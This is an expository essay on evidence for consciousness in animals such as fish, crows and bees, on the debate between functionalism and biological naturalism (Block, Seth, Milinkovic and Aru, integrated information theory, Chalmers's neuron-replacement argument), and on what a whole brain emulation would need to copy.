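Birch avoids describing the mechanism of consciousness at all. He relies only on the assumption behind his markers, that awareness makes certain abilities easier. Theories that locate consciousness in the cortex and theories that locate it in the midbrain can both accept this. It does rule out the view that consciousness makes no difference to thinking or learning. The research would then go as follows:

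1. Find out which abilities awareness makes easier in people, starting with the three on his preliminary list.
2. Look for the same abilities in the animal.
3. Mask the stimuli, or distract the animal, and see whether these abilities all disappear together while simpler ones, such as learning about stimuli that overlap in time, remain.
4. Compare species to see whether the abilities also tend to evolve together.

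The third step is the most original. An animal can't tell us whether masking has removed its awareness. But if several different abilities disappeared at once while simpler ones survived, this would be evidence both that the mask had removed awareness and that the lost abilities depended on awareness.

That pattern has another possible explanation. Masking also weakens the signal in the brain, and a weaker signal might disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones even in an animal that was never conscious of anything. To separate the two explanations, researchers could dim the stimulus without masking it until the animal did as badly on one of the difficult tasks as it did with masking. If only the signal's strength mattered, dimming and masking should then have similar effects on the other tasks.

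Even a clear result would leave part of the specificity problem unsolved, because it would support consciousness in bees, for example, without showing which features of a bee's brain were responsible. Shevlin therefore defends a modified version, which he calls the modest theoretical approach. As de Weerd explains it, detailed theories and Birch's kind of research correct each other as evidence comes in.

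*Integrating mammalian and non-mammalian consciousness research* suggests using a general model to describe the roles that any conscious brain has to fill, and separate models to describe how mammals, birds or insects fill them. Researchers would use the general model to decide what to look for in a new species, and revise it when a feature turned out to be peculiar to mammals. This is a good way to organise the research, but researchers would need reason to think that an animal is conscious before dropping a feature from the general model because that animal lacks it.

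### Unlimited associative learning

The general model in that proposal is unlimited associative learning, a theory by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. They began with a list of features that they think are jointly enough for minimal consciousness, including unified perception, broadcasting of information, flexible valuation, goal-directed behaviour and a distinction between self and other. They then looked for a single ability that an animal could have only if all of these were in place, and chose an open-ended form of learning. Zacks and Jablonka list four things that an animal with this ability can do:

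1. It can tell apart new patterns made of many features, and new combinations of its own actions.
2. It can learn by trace conditioning.
3. It can change how it values what it has learned, and so set different priorities in different situations.
4. It can build on earlier learning, for example by learning that a light predicts a tone that already predicts food.

The learning is called "unlimited" because so many patterns are possible. Twenty features, each present or absent, can form 2²⁰ patterns, or just over a million, and no animal could inherit a separate response to each one. The first two abilities on the list require integration, and the third requires valuation. In the theory, selection happens in a central unit where information from the senses, memory, movement and value systems comes together.

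Zacks and Jablonka think that vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives learn in this way. Worms that learn only simple associations do not, and many people would find the theory's dividing line plausible. In *Consciousness* (2025), Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that this kind of learning drove the evolution of consciousness, and that conscious animals then changed evolution by making choices based on what they perceived and felt. For example, a mating display works only if it appeals to the animal watching it.

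The theory treats this learning as a marker of consciousness, so it does not imply that an animal is conscious only while learning. The main question is whether anything could learn like this without being conscious. A computer program might do all four things, and the theory could exclude it only by requiring the underlying features as well as the learning. We would then have to say how closely a program must match those features, which raises the specificity problem again. Fitch and colleagues report that Chittka and colleagues also doubt that the function of consciousness is tied to associative learning, while accepting that felt emotions can improve such learning.

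#### How it relates to the global workspace

In both workspace theory and unlimited associative learning, specialised systems for perception, movement, memory and value send information to a central network, which sends signals back. Workspace theory adds dedicated attention networks and relies on a particular type of neuron with long connections across the cortex. Unlimited associative learning requires neither, because attention can result from active networks suppressing their competitors, and different brain structures can serve as the central network.

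This makes it easy to treat the human workspace as the mammalian version of a more general system. But Ginsburg and Jablonka took some of the features on their list from workspace theory, so we should expect the two theories to be similar, and their similarity is not independent support for either.

### A workspace in early vertebrates

If the general system is older than mammals, some other part of the brain must once have served as its hub. Zacks and Jablonka argue that this was the forerunner of the hippocampus. They base their argument on the brains of living fish, which have a counterpart of the hippocampus that evolved from the same ancestral part as ours.

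Fish bring their senses together in two places. The tectum, on top of the midbrain, combines vision with hearing, touch and other senses, while the forebrain handles smell. Damage to the tectum can impair a fish's ability to orient itself more than removing its eyes does. Signals from both places and from the value systems reach the fish counterpart of the hippocampus, whose output eventually affects movement.

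Several features of this region fit workspace theory. It has many internal feedback connections, which could keep information active. Few of its neurons fire at any time. Most of the output from the fish pallium also has to pass through it, which would limit how much information could affect behaviour at once. On this proposal, the region served as both event memory and workspace in early vertebrates, and later, in mammals, the hippocampus specialised in memory while the neocortex took over much of the integration.

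As far as Zacks and Jablonka know, nobody has looked for ignition in fish, so the most important evidence is missing. They predict that it occurs, especially when a fish is learning something complicated or making a difficult decision. They base this prediction on wiring in the fish brain that resembles that of the mammalian hippocampus, where part of a memory can suddenly reactivate the whole pattern. The similarity makes ignition in fish more likely, but it doesn't show that the activity spreads through the brain as it would in a workspace.

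Damage to the hippocampus leaves people unable to remember new experiences, but they can still see and talk about what is in front of them. This would be strong evidence against a hippocampal workspace in humans. Fish could still have one if memory and the workspace separated later in evolution, so the proposal needs to be tested in fish.

Merker's theory gives the main role to the midbrain, which includes the tectum. Zacks and Jablonka's proposal predicts that if a fish learned to report a faint light, activity in its counterpart of the hippocampus would differ sharply between the lights it reported and the ones it missed. Recording from both regions at the same time would be a good start. Removing the hippocampal counterpart would be less informative, because goldfish without a forebrain still flee electric shocks and might do so without any awareness.

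Even if the workspace moved from one region to another, consciousness could still depend on a type of circuit. Zacks and Jablonka cite work that found hidden layers and columns in the fish region, as well as feedback connections, and compared these features to the sensory cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The function may have moved into new tissue wired in much the same way.

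## Whether the living material matters as well as the function

Crows, octopuses and bees have brains with very different layouts, but they all have living neurons, which communicate mostly by releasing chemicals at synapses, the junctions between cells. If all of these animals are conscious, neurons can support consciousness in very different arrangements. But because all of them have neurons, we can't tell from them whether silicon could support it too.

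Functionalists can treat an octopus brain and a computer as two more kinds of hardware. Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks animals distantly related to us differ from computers more than this suggests.

The animals don't support biological naturalism either, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Seth defends this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He says that every known conscious system is alive, and that this makes his view no more speculative than computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. But every animal is alive, so any conscious animals we find will be alive whichever view is correct.

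### How far nature varies the material

Mallatt and Feinberg compared wide squid nerve fibres with myelin-coated fish ones. Both carry signals by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through a living membrane, and myelin itself consists of membrane from neighbouring living cells. The comparison doesn't show that anything except a living cell could carry such signals, or that the speed of these fibres has much to do with experience.

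Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, are a more radical case. Their line may have been the first surviving line to branch off from all other animals. Unlike comb jellies, sponges have no neurons, so if comb jellies did branch off first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges had neurons and lost them.

Researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct five neurons from the nerve net beneath a comb jelly's skin, and found that the cells share one continuous outer membrane instead of meeting at synapses. But these neurons produce electrical signals with ion channels, as ours do, and they contain neuropeptides, small molecules that nerve cells use as chemical signals.

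If comb jellies did evolve neurons separately, cells that signal by moving ions across a membrane evolved twice. Perhaps no other kind of signalling works as well, or perhaps nervous systems could only evolve from cells that already had membranes and ion channels. We would need evidence that comb jellies are conscious before they could help show whether consciousness can arise from a very different nervous system.

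### Block on roles and realizers

The philosopher Ned Block thinks comb jellies might be evidence that the details of living brains matter. His 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* argues that researchers have accepted computational functionalism too quickly. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he gave the example of addition, which electrical relays or mechanical gears can perform. Block asks whether the computations involved in consciousness would produce it in any physical system that performs them, or only in some.

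Block doesn't think the particular chemical ingredients matter. Neurons fire by moving ions such as calcium and potassium, and he allows that other ions might work just as well, or even a silicon device that worked in a similar way. By analogy, the difference between an abacus and an electronic calculator might matter on his view, but not whether the abacus is made of wood or iron.

Block's main candidate for a mechanism that matters is electrochemical signalling. Signals in our brains are electrical within a neuron and chemical between neurons. The comb jelly appears, at one stage of its life at least, to have an almost purely electrical nervous system, with chemical synapses only where it connects to the senses and muscles. The comb jelly line didn't lead to more complex animals, while animals with electrochemical nervous systems include insects, octopuses and us. He calls this idea speculation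 and says that the evidence about which animals came first is changing.

Comb jellies provide weak evidence about consciousness. They are a single lineage that differs from ours in many other ways, and their neuropeptides suggest that even their nerve net uses some chemical signals. Chemical synapses could also have helped animals become more complex without being what makes them conscious. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block considers whether chemical synapses matter because they allow learning or let one neuron inhibit another. He admits that some electrical synapses can inhibit neurons too.

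Block argues more generally that carrying out the computations that describe a process doesn't always produce the process. A computer can do all the computations involved in water freezing without anything freezing. But a machine that does the computations involved in reasoning arguably is reasoning. Block says we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. He chose that figure because he sees no reason to favour either possibility, so it doesn't summarise a body of evidence.

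Oddly, his distinction means that a sophisticated program may seem more likely to be conscious than a bee if we look for systems that compute as people do, but the bee will seem more likely if we look for biological mechanisms like ours.

#### What would the mechanism do?

The SelfAwarePatterns post objects, as the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau also has, that Block names no mechanism that would make biology necessary. It adds that anything that carries out a function has a causal role at a lower level. If experience turned out to require the release of chemicals between cells, we could describe what this release does and ask whether something else could do it. The disagreement would then be about how finely to describe the functions, and a functionalist could accept a very fine description. Block replies that if we keep describing lower levels, we eventually reach processes that aren't computations.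 Even if that is true, those processes could still be functions.

The idea is also hard to test, because experiments that rely on people's reports can't easily separate the importance of a mechanism from the importance of its effects. People report their experiences by speaking or pressing buttons, both of which require neurons to fire. If a chemical process changed someone's experience without changing which neurons fired, or when, the person's report would stay the same. If it did change the firing, the change in the report would show that the process matters to what the brain does, but a functionalist could say that any other process with the same effect on firing would serve equally well.

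### Seth's case for life

A keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, disputes Block's description of the debate as a choice between role and realizer. It proposes that biological naturalism is better understood as the claim that role and realizer are inseparable in living, conscious beings. Seth's paper gives several reasons for this view.

One example, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide. This gas carries signals between neurons, but it spreads freely through cell membranes instead of crossing at a synapse. A silicon neuron would need to detect it at an impractically large number of places. Another example comes from Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some neurons' spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to signal, help prevent a build-up of damaging molecules. A neuron may therefore send a signal partly to keep itself healthy.

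These examples are good evidence that a simple electronic switch can't replace a neuron, but much weaker evidence that nitric oxide or cell maintenance contributes to experience. A spike that protects the cell affects neighbouring cells in the same way as any other spike, so a model of the brain could include those spikes even if it had no damaging molecules to remove.

Seth mentions a way to test how much of this detail matters to what a brain does. Programmers can usually predict a program's next step without knowing the voltages inside the chip, because engineers design computers that way. Researchers have developed measures of whether other complex systems can also be predicted without their lower-level details. If a brain's firing patterns predicted its activity as well as the firing patterns and the underlying chemistry did together, the chemistry would matter only through the firing.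 Seth expects lower-level details to matter more in brains than in computers.

#### From prediction to staying alive

His positive argument starts from predictive processing, a theory of how the brain perceives. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses its errors to improve the predictions. What we consciously perceive is its best guess about what is causing the signals.
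2. Some of these predictions are about the body, such as its temperature and blood pressure. They help to keep the body within safe limits, and emotions feel good or bad because of this work.
3. The work of staying alive continues all the way down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and boundaries.
4. The same mathematics describes the brain's predictions and the cell's self-maintenance, so experience may be continuous with life itself.

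The fourth step relies on the free energy principle. In this theory, free energy is a quantity that is always at least as large as the creature's "surprise" at its sensory signals:

free energy ≥ −log P(signals)

Here P is the probability of the signals under the creature's own model of the world, so less probable signals produce a larger surprise. A creature that keeps its free energy low will tend to stay in states that are probable under its model, which for a person include a body temperature near 37°C. Metabolism also involves minimising free energy, in the older, thermodynamic sense. Seth suggests that these two kinds of minimisation may in some physical sense be the same, but acknowledges that researchers still debate how they are connected.

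Even if they are the same, it doesn't follow that experience requires life. Bacteria maintain themselves too, and Seth's argument doesn't imply that all living things are conscious. He leaves open what separates conscious life from the rest, but suggests that some forms of life may not need to combine signals from the body and surroundings to guide actions that help them survive. Combining signals for this purpose looks very much like integration and valuation. Seth therefore seems to need functions as well as life, and a functionalist can ask what life adds once a system has those functions. He answers that thinking of ourselves as living things explains what experience is like, including why emotions feel good or bad. This is a reason to study the connection between life and experience, but a system might regulate something other than a living body in the same way.

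Seth distinguishes several ways the material could matter, and they have different consequences for machines:

| What consciousness might depend on | Example | What a conscious machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Computations that only some materials can carry out | Computations that can't be separated from their hardware | Hardware with the right properties |
| Functions that aren't computations | Electric fields or precise timing | Another material that can perform them |
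| Properties of living material itself | Metabolism | To be alive in some relevant sense |

He leans towards the last of these. Even then, he doesn't insist on carbon, and he says that his case may be "wrong altogether".

Godfrey-Smith is more specific about which activity might matter. Besides the firing of neurons, living brains have electrical oscillations across cell membranes. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness arises from these oscillations and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. Godfrey-Smith (2026) is more cautious, describing his hypothesis as likely to contain at least some truth. Researchers can measure and disturb oscillations, unlike life in general. But disturbing them will usually also change how neurons fire, which makes it hard to tell which change affected a person's experience.

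### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between Block's opponents and Seth. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, published online in 2025, they accept that brains compute but deny that they compute as digital computers do. They call their view biological computationalism and identify three differences between brains and digital computers.

Brains combine separate events with continuous change. A neuron either spikes or doesn't, but the voltages and chemicals around it vary smoothly, and each kind of activity affects the other. Brains also lack a clean division between software and hardware. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Plawiuk, 2025) reproduces the researchers' explanation that causes act across many scales at once, from the channels in a membrane to the whole brain, so changing the physical parts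 changes the computation. According to the summary in New Savanna (2025), limits on energy also shape how a brain learns, how stable it is and how information flows through it.

Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes the phrase "the substrate is the algorithm". If this is right, a different machine could not run a brain's program, because the program does not exist separately from the brain. People who want to create artificial consciousness would then have to look for the right kind of physical system rather than the right code (Research in Estonia, 2026).

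Seth describes a related idea, "mortal computation". Ordinary software can outlive the machine it runs on because computers use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. A brain runs on too little energy to do this, so any computation it performs probably depends on the particular properties of its tissue and ends when that tissue dies.

Even if all of this describes brains well, it doesn't show that a digital model would lack consciousness. Digital computers can approximate continuous processes very closely, though generally not exactly. Real neurons vary at random, and if the model's errors were smaller than this ordinary variation, it would be hard to see why they should matter. Small errors could grow until the model's thoughts differed from the original person's, but a small random change in a living brain could alter its thoughts too, and nobody would expect the person to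 lose consciousness.

Milinkovic and Aru could answer that consciousness requires the continuous physical processes themselves, which even an accurate model only represents. They would then need evidence that these processes contribute something besides their effects on the rest of the brain. The energy limits raise the same question. They help explain why evolution built brains as it did, but a brain with an unlimited supply of sugar might work the same way.

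Rejecting computational functionalism wouldn't rule out conscious machines either. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that theories that explain consciousness by non-computational functions, or by something other than functions, can allow a machine to be conscious. It also notes that only about a third of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey accepted functionalism, so the view is less dominant than its critics sometimes suggest.

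### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives no special importance to life, but it still implies that an ordinary computer could lack the consciousness of the brain it simulates. This conflicts with the common view, reported in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024), that whether AI could be conscious depends on how closely consciousness is linked to biology.

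As Seth explains the theory, an experience is identical to a certain cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. The structure has to be integrated, which means roughly that you can't divide the system into parts without losing some of the links between its present state and its past and future. Integration requires feedback, so on this theory a network whose signals travel only forwards has no consciousness, whatever it does.

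A very small system shows how two devices can do the same thing and differ in this respect. Suppose units A and B each copy the other's previous state:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | On |
| 2 | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | On |

You could produce the same four rows with a chain of four separate pairs of units, where each pair sets the next. According to integrated information theory, the original pair could have a tiny amount of consciousness, but the chain would have none because nothing in it feeds back.

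In a computer simulation of a brain, the simulated neurons feed back to one another, but the theory concerns the physical connections between the parts of the computer, which are very different from those in a brain. A perfect functional copy could therefore lack the original's experience. A silicon machine with enough physical feedback of the right kind could still be conscious.

Bird brains have plenty of feedback, so integrated information theory gives no reason to exclude birds for lacking cortical layers. Calculating a whole brain's integrated information is impractical, so researchers studying people often instead stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the resulting activity is. A similar measurement could help compare a crow with a person, but it couldn't settle whether a simulation is conscious. An accurate simulation would show the same complex response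 in its simulated neurons, and the theory could still imply that the computer running it felt nothing.

This makes the theory's claim about simulations very hard to test. The brain and the simulation would behave identically and give the same answers to questions about their experiences. Support for the claim would have to come from evidence that the theory is right about brains, and Seth notes that the theory is intensely controversial.

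### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that the material doesn't matter imagines changing it gradually. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out the version that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 1996. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

1. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
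2. They continue until no neurons are left. The result, called Robot, has the same functional organisation as Dave and behaves in the same way.
3. If Robot isn't conscious, Dave's experience must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, then replacing a single neuron ended a rich experience completely. Chalmers thinks this would be arbitrary and unlike anything else in nature.
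5. If it faded, someone halfway through the series, called Joe, would see dull pink shirts and hear only a distant rumble. But Joe would still insist that the colours were bright and the crowd was loud, because his chips do whatever Dave's neurons did. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person in working order could be so wrong about his own experience.
6. So Robot is probably conscious.

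Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have the same kind of experience.

Block objects that the argument assumes what it should prove. If consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material will change Joe's experience. Seth adds that Joe need not notice, because a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Chalmers would say Joe's mistake is much stranger than failing to notice a small difference. He says Joe's thinking still works properly, but this is true only if working properly means having the right functional organisation, which is part of what Block disputes.

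Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that the chips are possible. A chip that copied the spikes but not the neuron's other effects, such as its electric field or its release of nitric oxide, would gradually change how the brain worked. Then Joe's behaviour might change too, and his fading experience would be less mysterious. As Mogensen explains, this doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which is only that if two systems had the same organisation, they would have the same experience. But if silicon can't reproduce that organisation, the principle gives us no reason to think that a silicon brain would be conscious.

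The argument also applies more directly to chips than to software. Each chip takes a neuron's place and physically affects the chips and neurons around it. In a computer simulation of a brain, a few processors may compute the activity of billions of neurons. Someone who accepts integrated information theory could agree that Robot is conscious and still deny that the simulation is.

#### Mogensen's reply

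Mogensen accepts the replacement for the sake of argument and suggests a third possibility besides sudden and gradual loss of consciousness. It may become indeterminate whether the person is conscious, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

He supposes that Dave's experience of the game is a pattern of activity across his whole brain, and that only activity in living neural tissue counts as brain activity. As the surgeons replace his neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. It is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, such as a duller one. Eventually so little tissue remains that the person definitely has no experience.

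On this account, the statement "he has Dave's experience" becomes slightly less true with each replacement. No particular neuron's removal definitely ends the experience, so it doesn't disappear suddenly in the way Chalmers rejected. Joe also never has a faded experience to misdescribe.

This reply has drawbacks. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think consciousness can't have borderline cases. We can easily imagine someone who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but it is much harder to imagine a creature for which it is neither true nor false that it feels anything. The version of the logic that Mogensen uses as an example also has the strange result that it is true that the experience stops between some pair of neighbours in the series, but not true of any particular pair.

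Mogensen considers his assumption about whole-brain patterns the weakest part of the reply. Workspace theory supports it, but recurrent processing theory, which requires only feedback within the sensory areas, doesn't. If Joe's experience of the game's colours depended on one small area and his experience of its sounds on another, surgeons could replace the first area and leave the second intact. On a view that requires living tissue, Joe might then hear the crowd but see nothing, while still claiming to see bright shirts. Mogensen wanted to avoid this sort of mistake, though he argues that theories of this kind already cast doubt on how well we know our own experiences.

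Mogensen claims only that the replacement argument is weaker than it seems, and that we should be less confident that consciousness can occur in very different materials. Carrying out the operation wouldn't settle the matter, because if the chips worked as Chalmers imagines, Dave would say throughout that the game looked and sounded the same, whether or not he was still experiencing it.

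## What an emulation of a human brain would have to copy

Even if a computer can support consciousness, anyone emulating a human brain would have to decide how much of it to copy. A model of every molecule would leave little out, but computers may never be able to run it. A model that copied only how the person converses would be easier to run, but might leave out whatever makes the person conscious.

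### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treat a brain as a state, x, that changes from moment to moment. One rule, f, gives the next state from the present state and the inputs, I. Another rule, g, turns the state into outputs, O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. To emulate the brain, the model's internal states must also change by the same rule as the brain's. A calculator can get the same answer to 17 × 6 as a schoolchild, but it doesn't emulate the child because it reaches the answer through different steps.

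The rule could describe anything from whole brain regions to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, and from level 4 onwards each includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in a classic AI program |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
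| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–9 | The state and location of protein complexes |
| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

An emulation can leave out the finer levels of detail only if brains have scale separation, meaning that large-scale activity doesn't depend on the details of much smaller events. Scale separation exists in computer chips but not in turbulent water. Nobody knows at what level it occurs in the human brain, or whether it occurs at any level above atoms.

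At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The consensus was that a scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

The poll was informal and concerned reproducing what brains do. Sandberg and Bostrom treat "mind emulation", in which the model has experiences like the original's, as a separate goal, which they set aside. They suggest that enough apparent success at emulation would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. It would be good evidence in the case of memory and reasoning, which we identify largely by what they do. It would be weaker evidence in the case of experience, because a model that copied the causes of our talk about experience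 would talk about experience whether or not it had any.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A popular proposal is that an emulation needs only the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts this because the map omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

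This is strong evidence that the wiring alone doesn't determine a person's state of mind. It is weaker evidence against Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, since a level 5 model tracks the effects of modulators and a level 6 model tracks their concentrations. Mandelbaum replies that emulation appealed to people because it seemed to need so little information, and that every extra level needs more. He thinks emulation would be unfeasible for a very long time if it required a copy of every molecule. But although dopamine matters, an emulation might need to copy only its concentration in each part of a cell, not the position of each molecule.

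Mandelbaum concludes that we must either accept that consciousness depends on our biology or become "subneural functionalists", who think the relevant functions lie below the level of whole neurons. A subneural functionalist can still expect an emulation to be conscious if it copies those functions too.

He also argues that an emulation without feelings might do nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. This would be a problem for a model that left out the chemistry of motivation, and its builders would notice that it was inactive. If a model reproduced everything motivation does to the rest of the brain, it would still act as the person had acted, though we might have to say that it didn't really want anything if wanting requires feeling.

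### Using tests to choose the detail

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes choosing an emulation's level of detail by testing the results. Some tests would compare the emulation's neural activity with a real brain's, including how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, and how closely groups of neurons synchronise. Others would compare behaviour, using puzzles, memory tasks, language tests and questions about the person's own past. The emulation should match the original person's scores, even low ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also be dyslexic.

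Such tests can reveal errors that nobody would see by inspecting the model. A computer has to simulate a brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so it helps to know when the steps are short enough.

Comparing neural activity may be difficult because the most likely way to scan a brain in enough detail is to slice it up. Researchers would need to record the person's brain activity beforehand or compare the emulation with typical brains. Becoming an emulation might also change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest doing the first tests straight after the upload.

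They call the tests necessary but not sufficient for judging how faithful an emulation is. This limitation is more serious for consciousness, because every test measures either what the model does or how its internal activity changes. If the right functions are enough for consciousness, passing the right tests is excellent evidence of it, but the tests can't show that those functions are enough.

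### Why a crow can't show what a human brain can lose

If crows are conscious, then not every conscious system needs a neocortex. But that wouldn't show that a human brain could lose its neocortex and stay conscious, because the human neocortex may do a job that the NCL and neighbouring regions do in crows. Similarly, fish can breathe without lungs, but a person can't, because a person has no gills to take over.

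The crow evidence supports the claim that something other than a neocortex can do whatever consciousness requires. It doesn't show that an emulation of a human brain can leave the neocortex out. An emulation that left it out and put nothing in its place would have no tissue, simulated or real, to do that job.

Evidence about what a human brain needs for consciousness has to come from humans, and it is mixed. Some children born with little cortex are responsive, and if Merker is right about them, they suggest that some consciousness might remain without a cortex. But their brains developed without one, whereas an emulation would copy a brain that had grown up depending on its cortex. An emulation of an adult brain with the cortex deleted would be more like adults in a vegetative state after massive cortical damage than like those children. It would be much more like either group than like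 a crow.

### Three imagined emulations

Suppose researchers scan a person's brain and build three emulations of it. They copy everything below the cortex in the same detail each time but vary how they model the cortex. A coarse-grained functionalist thinks consciousness depends on large-scale tasks, such as sharing selected information across the brain, while a neuron-level functionalist thinks it depends on what each neuron does.

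| How the emulation treats the cortex | Evidence from animals | Coarse-grained functionalist | Neuron-level functionalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every neuron | Hardly relevant | Conscious | Conscious, with Ruth's experiences |
| Uses bird-like clusters with the same hubs and feedback | Some support from crows | Probably conscious | Uncertain |
| Uses a module that matches only inputs and outputs | None | Depends on what the module does inside | No reason to expect the cortex's contribution |

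#### Every neuron copied

This emulation keeps the layers, columns, circuits and hubs of Ruth's cortex, so whether it is conscious doesn't depend on whether crows can be conscious without those structures. Both kinds of functionalist would expect it to be conscious, as long as its model neurons respond to modulators as hers did. People who think living material matters to consciousness would disagree.

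The evidence from crows therefore has little bearing on the kind of emulation most researchers want to build. It is useful only when someone proposes to leave out part of the brain's structure.

#### Bird-like clusters

Rearranging a brain's layers of neurons into clusters would be drastic in living tissue but could have almost no effect in software. The computer stores a list of which neurons affect which, and a neuron's position matters only through effects such as how long a signal takes to arrive or how a chemical spreads. If the programmers kept those effects the same, they could give every neuron new coordinates and the program would run exactly as before. The best-supported lesson from birds, that a brain region can contribute to consciousness without layers, would then make no difference to the emulation.

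A more serious change would replace Ruth's local circuits with circuits like those in the bird pallium, while keeping the hubs and the feedback between regions. If crows are conscious and the NCL contributes to their experience, then circuits of this kind can take part in consciousness, which gives this emulation some support. But nobody knows whether circuits that work in a crow's brain would work with a human thalamus and brainstem. Birds also have layers and columns in their sensory areas, so crows offer less support for replacing Ruth's visual cortex than for replacing her prefrontal cortex.

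A coarse-grained functionalist who accepts workspace theory might not care how an emulation's visual cortex worked, as long as it sent the right information to the workspace. Block would object that people experience more than the workspace holds. He relies on an experiment by George Sperling, which Mandelbaum describes. People briefly saw twelve letters in three rows of four, and afterwards could name only three or four of them. But if a cue told them which row to report, even after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve.

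If Block is right, some experience may arise in the sensory areas themselves, and their local circuits might matter. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people may have stored the other letters unconsciously until the cue indicated which to retrieve. Still, a builder who preserved only the workspace would be relying on Block being wrong.

A neuron-level functionalist can't use the replacement argument about Dave here, because Ruth's new cortex would have a different fine organisation. The argument doesn't establish whether that would make her experience different, poorer or absent.

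#### A module that matches inputs and outputs

Suppose the module receives every signal that the rest of Ruth's brain would send to her cortex, and returns exactly what her cortex would have returned. She would say the same things and solve the same puzzles, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the module would only simulate her cortex.

In principle the module could be a giant table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, but nobody could build one. With just 1,000 input fibres, each either firing or silent at each of ten moments, the table would need 2^10,000 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A workable module would have to compute its outputs. To behave like Ruth, it would have to combine information, remember it and compare options, so it might end up doing many of the same large-scale tasks as her cortex.

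That is why a coarse-grained functionalist can't judge the module from its inputs and outputs alone. The module might qualify if it contains something like a workspace, but this raises the specificity problem again, because we would have to say how similar to a workspace it must be. A neuron-level functionalist would find nothing in the module that corresponds to Ruth's cortical neurons, and so would have no reason to expect it to add what they added to her experience.

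The animal evidence doesn't support the claim that this emulation is conscious, because the case for consciousness in crows, octopuses and bees relies on their sharing both behaviour and inner organisation with us. The emulation might still feel something if Merker's theory is right, because the researchers copied Ruth's midbrain neuron by neuron. In that case the copied midbrain would produce the consciousness, and the module would only supply detail to it.

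### Keeping consciousness and keeping Ruth

An emulation could be conscious without being much like Ruth. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Whether even an individual emulation would be Ruth herself, or only someone very like her, is a separate philosophical question.

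People who can't form new memories after damage to the hippocampus are still conscious, so losing memories doesn't have to end experience. But preserving memories may require a very accurate copy of the brain. Neuroscientists generally think that memories depend on the connections between neurons, and software that traces these connections in brain scans makes mistakes. Linssen and Koene point out that missing connections could erase or distort memories, causing a person to wake up with amnesia. Even in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 50 million connections, a 1% error rate would mean 500,000 mistakes. A few random errors might do no harm, because a memory probably depends on many connections, but nobody knows how many errors would be too many.

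Copying a person's character may also require chemical detail. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of the COMT gene that affects how quickly the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine and is associated with differences in working memory. An emulation that gave everyone the same dopamine system might keep a person's memories but change how well they could think about them.

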